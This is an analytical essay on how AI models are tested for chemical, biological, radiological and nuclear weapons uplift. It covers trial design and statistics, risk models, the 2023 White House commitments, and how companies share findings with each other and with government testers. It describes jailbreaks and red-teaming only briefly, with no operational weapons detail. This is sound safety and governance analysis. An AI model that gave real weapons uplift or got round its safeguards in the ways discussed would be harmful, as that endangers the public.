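In chemistry, the hardest part may also come at a different stage than in biology. Aum Shinrikyo's trouble was carrying out its attack, not producing the nerve agent, so a test of whether a model can explain chemical synthesis might measure help that such a group wouldn't need. Some problems in biology, such as the wrong DNA sequences that models gave Active Site's novices, have no direct equivalent in chemistry or nuclear engineering.

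An infectious organism can keep spreading after its release, whereas a chemical weapon harms only the people exposed to the chemical. A small uplift in biology could therefore matter more than a large one in chemistry.

Government control can also change while the models stay the same. When Nover asked what laws her office needed, Callahan said it would be great to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in force. Congress let these US security rules for sites that hold dangerous chemicals lapse in 2023. Without such rules, the same chemistry advice from a model is probably more dangerous, and no test of the model would detect the added risk.

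## What can an uplift study not show?

An uplift study measures what particular people did with a particular model on particular tasks. Anyone setting safeguards needs to know about other people, later models and real attacks, and has to make assumptions to apply the results to them. Researchers can weaken most of these assumptions, but each way of doing so takes money or time, or makes the study less realistic. Most of the examples come from biology, but the same limits apply to studies of chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

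### Ten people on each side

Suppose 2 of 10 people complete a task with only the internet, and 5 of another 10 complete it with a model. The risk ratio is 2.5, which looks alarming.

A two-sided exact test measures how easily chance could produce this result. Seven of the 20 people succeeded. If the model made no difference, every set of seven people was equally likely to be the one that succeeded, and there are 77,520 such sets. In 13,560 of them, at least five of the seven have the model, and in another 13,560, at least five are in the internet-only group. A split at least this uneven would therefore occur by chance alone in about 35% of such trials (p ≈ 0.35).

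The trial therefore doesn't show whether the model helps, and it can't rule out a large effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 10. If the model raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, a trial of this size would have only about a 13% chance of finding a significant difference. A result of "no significant uplift" is weak evidence that the model is harmless, since a trial this small would usually produce the same result for a worrying model.

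To show that a model is safe, researchers must decide in advance how large an increase they could tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. This takes many more people than detecting a large increase. About 45 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50%. Ruling out a rise of 10 percentage points would take about 250 in each group, even if the model had no effect. Active Site's laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so a trial of 500 people would cost around $6 million at that rate.

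*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Each group would then need about 70 people rather than 45. The stricter level is sensible for a claim that a product works, but less suitable for a safety test because it makes a real danger easier to miss. OpenAI raised this concern about its own GPT-4 study.

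Reflection's trial of its Beam model had ten people in each group. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, nine of the ten using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using the rival model, Kimi K3. With only one non-zero score in ten, the true rate of non-zero scores with Beam could be as high as about 45%. When nearly everyone scores zero, the task also can't show which of the two models helps more.

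Larger studies are possible. For the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom 527 took part and wrote about 700 plans. Four to six experts marked each plan, making at least 2,800 assessments in total. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

The negative results for the other three domains are weaker evidence of no uplift than they seem, because the bar for a material gain was high. The gain had to be large and statistically significant both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise a plan. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. This rule makes positive results convincing, but it will miss some real effects. The model came close to the material threshold in chemistry, where it improved the operational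 side of plans people were revising.

Romero-Severson and colleagues would give up formal hypothesis tests. They argue that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that depends on one unambiguous answer. But Anthropic had already set numerical limits for that kind of decision for its planning trial.

### Which internet?

"Beyond internet search" has a less obvious meaning now that search engines display AI-written answers. Researchers have to choose between two unsatisfactory controls. They can remove the AI answers, so that the control group searches in a way that few people still do, or leave them in and compare one language model with another.

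Each choice answers a different question.

| What the control group uses | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The web without AI answers | How much language models have added altogether |
| The web as people now find it | How much a separate chatbot adds to what everyone already has |
| An earlier or rival model | How much one more release would add |

Suppose 10% of people succeed with a plain web search, 20% with a search engine that includes AI answers, and 25% with a new model. The model's risk ratio is 2.5 against plain search but only 1.25 against search with AI answers, although the model and its users are the same. As search engines improve, a model's measured uplift can shrink without the model becoming less dangerous.

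Web search without AI answers is the right control for testing whether language models have increased access to weapons information, because those answers also come from a language model. This control is artificial, and will become more so, but it keeps the baseline fixed.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. A moving comparison point can hide a gradual build-up of uplift, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. For example, if five successive models each raised the success rate by a fifth over the one before, together they would multiply it by about two and a half.

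Keeping a control group away from chatbots is also hard. Another interviewee pointed out that people in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. If a model raises success from 10% to 30% and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's success rate becomes 14%. The study would then find that the model multiplies success by about 2.1 instead of 3.

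Paskov and colleagues list several precautions against cheating. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, block websites, monitor what people use, and offer an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. But excluding participants who cheated can unbalance the groups, especially if they were the ones who were stuck.

Tighter control also makes the study less like real life. A real attacker could email a scientist under a false pretext or post a question on a forum, but Active Site's participants were not allowed to. A more realistic trial would let both groups use every source an attacker might use and give only one group the model. The extra sources could lower the measured uplift by replacing the model's help, or raise it by making that help more useful. They would also make cheating harder to detect, because a control participant could ask someone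 who has a chatbot.

### Novices or trained scientists?

Most uplift trials have recruited novices, and some people concerned with biosecurity think this is the wrong priority. A trained scientist knows what to ask a model and can spot a bad answer, so scientists will probably benefit from a new model ability before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, people with partial training may have been getting dangerous help for years. Past attackers often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 were probably the work of a senior biodefence researcher.

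Trained scientists are difficult to study because they differ so much. If random assignment puts a professor with 20 years' experience in one group and a recent PhD graduate in the other, the difference in their experience may hide the model's effect. The proposed solution is to use each scientist as their own control. Each does two matched tasks, one with only the web and one with the model, and half use the model first.

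A trial can need far fewer participants if each scientist does one task with the model and one without. Suppose the model adds 10 points to a score out of 100, scientists' average scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each scientist's own scores have a standard deviation of 8 points across tasks. A trial with two separate groups would need about 145 people for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. A trial in which each scientist did both tasks would need about a dozen.

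Testing each scientist both with and without the model can reduce the number of participants needed, but this depends on the two tasks being equally difficult and the model helping most people by a similar amount. Scientists who use the model first may also apply what they learned from it to the task they do without it. Reversing the order for half of them can reveal this problem but not remove it. Experts are expensive, and a task hard enough to challenge them in a dangerous field might produce results too hazardous to record.

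The case for testing novices is that there are far more of them than experts. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology and about 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If one person in a million wanted to cause a pandemic, there would be about 20 such people in the larger group and probably none in the smaller one.

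Supporters of expert trials can reply that one trained attacker is more likely to succeed and could do more damage. A small trial with scientists gives an earlier warning, while a larger one with novices is more useful for estimating how many additional people a model would enable. If there is money for only one trial, science graduates with little laboratory experience seem the best choice of participants, because they are numerous and can judge at least some of a model's answers. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested models with experienced biologists.

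Whatever their training, participants are stand-ins for people researchers cannot recruit. Participants also know whether they have a model, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Their skill with chatbots also affects the result. One interviewee, who works at an AI company, expected that a complete beginner would gain little from a model at first but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can offer training or balance the groups by experience, as Gupta and colleagues tried to do, but training makes the result more relevant to skilled users and less so to ordinary ones.

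### Practice tasks and real attacks

No one can ethically run a trial in which participants make a weapon, so researchers instead use harmless materials, supply things an attacker would have to obtain, or ask for a written plan. Each substitution could make the task easier or harder than the real one, and usually nobody can check by how much. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the reliance of laboratory work on tacit knowledge also make it harder to measure uplift and set a credible baseline.

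In the Amazon study, experts estimated an average 23% chance that the radiological plans written or revised with the model would get a weapon to its target, compared with 7% for the biological plans. These are opinions about plans that nobody carried out. Researchers could compare the estimates with the results of real attempts, and Gupta and colleagues used historical cases to set their thresholds. But successful attacks with these weapons are so rare that past cases are only a rough guide.

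The researchers also chose each participant's weapon and target, so the study couldn't measure whether a model would help with those decisions. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most tests cover.

A task that leaves out steps can exaggerate a model's importance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has two planning stages, each with a 30% chance of success, and a physical stage with a 0.1% chance. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.001, or about 1 in 11,000. If a model raises the chance at both planning stages to 90%, the attack becomes nine times as likely to succeed, but the overall chance is still only about 1 in 1,200.

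Leaving out routes can have the opposite effect. If an attacker can get through a stage in more than one way, a trial that shows no uplift for one way provides little evidence about the others. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned against ruling out untested routes.

A series of harmless trials could cover more stages, including obtaining materials, but it would be slow, and researchers might have to warn suppliers, who would then behave differently. Several interviewees suggested that organisations share a library of tasks, which would spread the cost and make studies easier to compare. But if the tasks leaked, developers could deliberately or accidentally train models on them, and the scores would lose much of their meaning.

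### By the time the results are in

If a trial takes months to run and months to write up, newer models will have replaced the ones it tested by the time the results appear. The model may also change during the trial. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in the model group gets the update on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but it measures a changing product instead of one model.

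Developers could fix this by keeping a frozen version of the model available to researchers for the length of a study. The results would then describe a known model precisely, though it would still be an old one. Researchers would also need the cooperation of the company whose model they were testing.

Another remedy is to give the old model and its successor quick written tests and use the difference in their scores to update the trial's result. This costs little and is probably better than ignoring the new model. But it assumes that a model with higher scores helps people more, and the large gap between novices' results on paper and in the laboratory shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

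People's skill at using models also changes. According to one interviewee, a trial measures how well people use a model now, while a safety decision often depends on how well they will use it in a few years. Repeating a trial with the same model and new participants would help to separate the effect of better models from that of more skilled users. The repeat would cost nearly as much as the original, and few funders will want to pay to test an obsolete model again.

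One inexpensive alternative is to compare customers who have a new model with those still waiting for it, since companies often release models in stages. This might show whether a model makes programmers faster, but it can't measure help with CBRN weapons, because people seeking that help are very rare and hide what they are doing.

### From uplift to expected harm

An uplift study cannot measure risk, even if it measures uplift perfectly. The expected harm from attacks in a year depends on how many people try, how likely each is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. An uplift study provides evidence about part of what determines the chance of success, and hardly any about the number of attempts or the damage.

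Righetti tried to estimate the rest for one scenario: an individual or very small group making a virus and starting an epidemic. His estimate combines six quantities: how many people of a given type exist, what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory, what share would be stopped, how many would try in a year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then asked what would happen if future AI enabled another 10% of STEM graduates to make such a virus and helped attackers produce satisfactory plans.

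The table shows his central estimates for the first part of this calculation. The last column is their product, the expected number of attempts per year by people able to make the virus, without accounting for any that are stopped.

| Group | People | Able to make the virus, now and with AI | Able people who would try, per million per year | Expected attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 0.3, unchanged | 0.009, then 0.018 |
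| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.006, then 0.132 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1%, then 1% | 0.01, then 0.02 | 0.002, then 0.040 |

People with doctorates account for about half of the expected attempts now but less than a tenth in the AI scenario. On these figures, most of the additional risk comes from graduates without specialist training, which is a reason to test that group.

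In Righetti's full simulation, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack was 0.15% now and about 1% in the AI scenario without added safeguards. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are long-run averages, since nobody would die in most years but millions might in a very bad one. He valued the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

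Righetti's ranges are very wide. In the AI scenario, his 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of that chance was 0.1% now and 0.6% with AI, and their median estimate of expected deaths in the AI scenario was 8,000. These estimates offer some reassurance, but they were not independent of Righetti's because the reviewers had read his analysis first.

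The risk depends heavily on how many people try, which no uplift trial measures. Righetti assumed that AI would double the rate of attempts among people without doctorates, and this accounts for nearly half of the expected attempts in the AI scenario. The assumption seems plausible, because people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible, but it is a guess. One reason for caution is that "most people don't want to do terrorism", as David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, told Transformer.

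The 10-point increase is also hypothetical. In Active Site's trial, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the increase in core-task completion with a model was 7 points. This is evidence against a 10-point increase for those participants with mid-2025 models, but not against one with newer models.

Peppin and colleagues are sceptical of the argument that access to information leads to attacks. In the 2025 version of their review, they found no empirical study that connected access to information through a language model with the later stages of an attack. They cited estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They also wanted researchers to examine every step from information to attack, and to give more attention to models built for biology.

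Righetti's central figures imply that about 430,000 people could already make the virus in a laboratory. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since his includes people who lack access to materials, but the gap shows how uncertain it is how many people can already do this. A low number doesn't settle the argument in the sceptics' favour either, because if very few people have the skill now, a model that could really teach it would increase their number by a larger factor.

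Multiplying six uncertain quantities can make the result look more scientific than it is. Righetti points out that experts using similar methods have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. But he argues that companies and governments have to make decisions anyway, and that an explicit calculation shows which assumptions they disagree about. Readers can change any of the assumptions in an online version of his model.

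Righetti's approach seems useful for finding out what matters, but much less useful for deciding whether the risk is 0.5% or 2%. Peppin and colleagues were right that evidence linking information to attacks was missing, and the wet-lab trials have since supplied only a small part of it. Their conclusion that models provided no meaningful uplift in information and planning is now out of date, because it relied on studies from 2023 and 2024. They also warned that dismissing the risk altogether would be irresponsible.

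### What outsiders can check

Many of these problems would matter less if outsiders could examine the studies. Of the 16 studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, nine were public, four were under review, and three would probably never be published because of security or commercial concerns. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, though the researchers repeatedly tried to reach others. Another interviewee complained that readers of developers' reports often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a test or wrote a plan.

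Companies have good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a dangerous answer could help someone looking for that information. But secrecy also protects weak studies from criticism. Readers usually can't tell whether a company left something out because it was dangerous, commercially valuable, or embarrassing.

Developers also have a stake in the results. Amazon's staff designed their CBRN study with Nemesys Insights, a contractor that later helped Reflection run its trial of Beam. The study found a problem with radiological weapons. Amazon says it then changed the model, as a company should, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when tested again. But in their paper on the study, Gupta and colleagues identify the model only as a pre-release frontier model and don't give the scores from the second test.

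Industry money can influence a study even when a separate organisation runs it. Funders may prefer questions whose answers they expect to like, and researchers may hope for another grant. Precautions such as Active Site's registered outcome and blinded assessors limit this risk. One interviewee noted that contracts can also guarantee the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues add that getting such terms can depend on researchers' bargaining power. Public funding would remove more of the conflict of interest, although researchers would still need developers to provide models without safeguards.

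STREAM, the reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, addresses part of the secrecy problem. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and produced a checklist and a three-page template. A developer following the standard would state the exact model version it tested, which safeguards were on, how many questions it asked, who marked the answers, how uncertain the scores were, and how people performed on the same test.

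Developers should say what evidence would show their conclusion to be wrong, whether they decided this in advance, how long they had to study the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. These less common disclosures may be the most valuable. If some details are too dangerous to publish, developers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the outside body, which needs enough time and expertise to review the details properly.

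McCaslin and colleagues justify the effort with examples from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, tobacco companies promoted flawed research, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These examples don't show that AI developers are doing the same. A checklist wouldn't stop a company willing to lie, though it would make omissions easier to spot.

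STREAM covers how developers report a test, not the test's quality, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a poor test. Its first version is designed for chemistry and biology benchmarks. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and includes only preliminary guidance on trials with people, in an appendix. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes 33 guidelines for such trials, but like STREAM, these are voluntary.

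## What did companies promise the White House in 2023?

STREAM and similar standards rely on developers to volunteer information about their tests. Several large companies had already made a broader voluntary promise to the Biden administration in 2023. They promised to test their models for most CBRN dangers, but they promised much less about sharing the results with one another.

Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments in three rounds. The White House named the first seven in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* and announced eight more in September 2023. Apple joined on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

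| Date | Companies |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| July 2024 | Apple |

xAI, Reflection and DeepSeek are not among the 16, so these promises don't cover their models.

The first seven companies agreed to the text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The September group agreed to a slightly different version, *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Both have the same eight commitments. The first (testing), second (sharing information) and sixth (public reports) matter most for CBRN weapons.

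### Testing, without the N in CBRN

In the first commitment, companies promised internal and external red-teaming of all major public releases of new models within scope, with help from independent experts. They also promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects, including "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as the way a system might "lower barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons.

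Nuclear weapons are missing from that list. They probably fall under the commitment's broader reference to national security concerns, but a signatory that tested only for biological, chemical and radiological risks would have covered every weapon type the companies named. Neither version explains the omission. One possible reason is that companies can't lawfully test a model for classified nuclear knowledge on their own. When OpenAI and Inflection described their testing in October 2023, both referred to the July commitments and used the wider term CBRN.

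The phrase "lower barriers to entry" implies a comparison with how high the barriers were before, so it comes close to the idea of uplift. But the companies didn't agree on a baseline for that comparison. A company could keep this promise by having a few experts question its model, without checking what the same experts could have found with a search engine.

None of the eight numbered commitments in the July text requires a company to delay or cancel a release because of what its testers find. The White House wrote in its introduction to the text that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before release.

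### "Work toward" sharing

In the second commitment, the companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about several subjects, including dangerous capabilities. The only definite action they promised was to establish or join a forum or similar mechanism, mainly to develop and adopt shared standards and good practices for safety. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new capabilities and emerging threats, and the companies will engage with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate".

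No company promised to give CBRN test results to a competitor. The companies didn't specify which findings they would share, with whom, how soon or in how much detail. A company could keep its promise by joining a forum and helping to write its guidelines, without revealing any test results.

The White House made the promise sound firmer than it was in its September announcement, where it wrote that companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments". It listed good safety practices, attempts to get round safeguards, and technical collaboration as examples, but left out dangerous capabilities, which the commitment itself includes.

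Companies have decent reasons to be cautious about sharing what they find. Exchanging sensitive information with competitors can break competition law, and disclosing a model's dangerous ability also reveals something about how good the model is. A commitment to share serious CBRN findings in confidence with one government agency would have avoided most of these problems, but the companies didn't make one.

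### Reports, as far as is responsible

In the sixth commitment, which is more definite, companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

Some exception of this kind is necessary, but each company decides what is responsible to disclose. The commitment doesn't require it to say when it has left something out, so a reader who finds nothing about chemical weapons in a report can't tell whether the company withheld the results or never ran a test.

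The rest of the sentence makes the exception for dangerous material less clear. Reports should also include the results of adversarial testing that the company used to judge whether the model was fit for release, and this item has no such exception. Red-teaming a model for weapons knowledge is both adversarial testing and an evaluation of a dangerous capability, so both items cover it. The White House's introduction is even blunter and describes companies as making the results of their risk assessments public. I doubt anyone intended companies to publish dangerous red-teaming results in full, and a company would surely rely on the exception.

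Suppose a signatory's testers find, before a planned release, that a new model makes it much easier to plan a chemical attack. The first commitment requires the company to run such tests, which it has done, and to publish a description of its testing procedures. Under the sixth, it must publish a report but may leave out the finding. Under the second, it must belong to a forum but doesn't have to tell the other members or any government what it found. Companies most need a confidential channel for results that are too dangerous to publish, but they promised least about sharing results confidentially.

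### Which models, and subject to what?

The September version differs from the July version in three ways that affect CBRN testing and sharing.

| | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in scope | More powerful overall than the current industry frontier | More powerful overall than the company's own most advanced model |
| Attention to weapons risks | For every model in scope | Where relevant to the model's capabilities and use |
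| Privacy and contracts | No specific qualification | Red-teaming and sharing to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations |

Suppose a company's best model scores 80 on some general measure of ability and the industry's best scores 100. If the company releases a model that scores 90, the September version of the commitments covers it but the July version doesn't. If the industry leader releases a cheaper model that scores 95, neither version covers it, even though it is more capable than any of the first company's models.

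This example assumes that "current" refers to the time of each release, but it could also mean the time of signing. The July text supports the second reading by giving GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of the frontier. So does the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, which describes the commitments as applying to the next generation of models. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, nearly every major model from the July signatories today would be in scope, rather than only those that beat every other model when released.

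Both versions cover only models that are more powerful "overall", so a model built for biology could be unusually dangerous in that field and still be excluded because it is worse at everything else.

The scope applies only to commitments that mention particular models. The promise to work toward sharing, the weakest of the three, mentions none, so it seems to be the broadest, covering what a company learns from any of its models.

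The qualification about contracts could matter because companies often hire outside specialists for red-teaming, and a confidentiality clause in a specialist's contract could prevent the company from passing on the results. The company usually helps write that contract, so it has some control over the limits on its own promise. The July commitments didn't include this qualification, though the White House described them, too, as consistent with existing laws and regulations.

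### Could anyone enforce the promises?

The White House said the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but the companies set no deadline for fulfilling any of them. They also named nobody to check their progress and agreed to no penalty for failure. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but without details of who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

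A company that broke its promises might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The commission has previously found that breaking a public promise may count as such a practice, and it had warned that it would watch generative AI companies' public statements.

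This threat is probably much stronger for some of the commitments than for others. If a company released a model within scope and published no report, the commission could point to a clear breach of an explicit promise. It would find it much harder to prove that a company had failed to "work toward" something, especially if the company belonged to a forum.

The commitments also have no fixed end date. The companies said they intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, so without such regulations they would continue indefinitely. The companies didn't specify whose regulations would count, or what would happen if new rules covered public reports but not sharing between companies. The White House presented the arrangement as temporary, describing the July commitments as a first step towards binding obligations and the September ones as a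 bridge to government action.

### What the companies told the British government

Three months later, companies gave the first good evidence of how they understood their promises. Before its AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, the UK government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including red-teaming and information sharing. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six companies that published answers. Inflection published its answers later, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists all seven companies, the same ones that had signed in July.

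OpenAI (2023) gave the most detail about CBRN. Before GPT-4's release, outside red-teamers had tested it in all four domains. They asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making the information less accurate. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to develop or obtain a weapon. It thought the main risk was that the model could quickly produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that a non-expert could understand.

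This test compared the model with internet search, which the commitments didn't require, and covered more than biology. But OpenAI didn't report the number of questions or testers, or separate results for the four domains. The testers also chose the questions themselves, so they may have favoured ones that suited a language model. For biology, more weight should go to the controlled study that OpenAI published three months later, in which GPT-4 saved participants no time.

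The commitments applied to DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI called its first major new model since signing, but not to GPT-4, which was on the market before OpenAI signed. Testers checked whether DALL-E 3 could draw diagrams or visual instructions that would help someone make, obtain or spread CBRN materials. They found minimal risk because the images were inaccurate, the model refused some requests, and anyone using the images would still need materials and access.

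The other companies had less to report. In Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the company said it was still scoping tests of dangerous capabilities in biosecurity and three other areas, which might be appropriate for future models. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* mentions a contract with a third party to test its model for misuse relevant to national security, without giving results. (Anthropic had published general conclusions from its biology red-teaming in July.)

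In *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), Inflection, a start-up building a personal AI assistant, described an effort to find out whether its models posed a biosecurity risk but reported no findings. It said that an expansion of its red-teaming to CBRN risks was "now underway" and would be part of the next phase of its work. It also said that a model that failed its internal safety standards could not launch, which is more than it had promised the White House.

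Inflection expressed general support for collaborating on information sharing. Its most specific proposal was for companies to share intelligence about hackers who might attack them, which would protect their models but wouldn't reveal what those models could do. It also wanted official channels for companies to report on their models to governments, and planned to work with policymakers on how to set them up.

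Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described something closer to sharing CBRN findings, which they called responsible disclosure. Five days after signing the commitments in July, Anthropic said it was briefing governments and other AI developers on the details of its biology findings and piloting a process for reporting such risks and ways to reduce them. It also wanted impartial third parties to run national security tests. This went well beyond the second commitment.

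In October, OpenAI reported that it had started a working group within the Frontier Model Forum, which it had launched that year with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The group was to create a way for developers to tell one another in confidence about serious risks, starting with national security subjects such as CBRN. Developers could then share evaluations and red-teaming lessons that would be too dangerous to disclose more widely. This was the closest any of these companies came to promising to show competitors its CBRN test results, but OpenAI described it as an aim and gave no date.

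Google DeepMind was more tentative about what was apparently the same project, writing that the forum's members had "begun to scope a possible Responsible Disclosure Process". Some members had already discovered capabilities and safeguards in "an area of security concern" and were considering using that research as a case study. Google DeepMind didn't name the area, though Anthropic's biology findings would fit the description.

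This approach came from cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* compares the process it wanted with the established practice of safely disclosing software flaws so that someone can fix them. The comparison works well for new ways to get round safeguards, because other developers can test their own models for the same weakness and block it. It works less well for dangerous knowledge, because a developer can add filters to a model it runs itself but can't take back published weights that people have already downloaded.

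## Have companies shared what they found?

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum set up the confidential channel that OpenAI had described in October 2023. Nobody has publicly named a CBRN finding that went through it. Companies also share what they know by giving government testers access to their models, funding research together and publishing results. Most of what outsiders know about the CBRN abilities of particular models comes from published results, most of which concern biology.

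### What has gone through the Forum?

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its member companies had signed a voluntary agreement by 28 March 2025. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining what members could share and setting up legal protections. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments don't belong to the Forum, nor do xAI and DeepSeek.

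Under the agreement, members can share information about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. They can also share information about threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and about "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum gives CBRN weapons development as an example of such a capability.

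The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that learns of a rival model's unusual ability in chemistry may use that information to design a better test, but not to improve its own product.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had "successfully shared the covered information". Read literally, that includes capabilities of concern, but the Forum's only examples were security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures.

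Under the agreement, the Forum developed guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that could have either a peaceful or a harmful purpose. The guidance comes with datasets for testing the answers and is the nearest thing to a CBRN finding. Members may well have shared test results while preparing it, but the Forum hasn't disclosed any. The Forum also didn't mention the unnamed "area of security concern" that Google DeepMind described in 2023 as a possible case study.

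Companies might share more jailbreaks than CBRN findings even if they all acted in good faith. A company that is warned a rival's model can plan a chemical attack learns mainly that it should test its own models for the same ability, which it probably does already.

Outsiders can check who signed the agreement, what it covers and how members may use the information, but not whether a member must share anything, how often each one has, or whether anyone has changed a model because of a CBRN warning. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but doesn't identify them. The agreement is voluntary, so there may be little to enforce. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online discussion site, notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces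 it.

The Forum could easily fix part of this by publishing how many warnings its members exchanged each year and how many concerned CBRN weapons, without describing any of the warnings.

In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. In May it was still working on that and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. The White House commitments had referred to sharing among companies and governments.

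### Letting governments test the models

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reports that the centre renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities and added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

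The new agreements date from 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the centre's tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. For nuclear testing, Anthropic worked with a different agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration.

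Government testers can test a model themselves, so they don't have to trust the company's tests. But they have limited time, and a company that has worked with the model for months may know of a problem they wouldn't think to look for. The published descriptions of the agreements cover testing and joint research, but include no requirement that a company hand over its own CBRN results.

The public learns little from this arrangement. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements provided no public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

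The centre has since stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a November 2026 Associated Press story in La Nación. It has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said that a White House office had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings on subjects including bioweapons, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

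The UK AI Security Institute has had unusually good access for a foreign agency. News Times (2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

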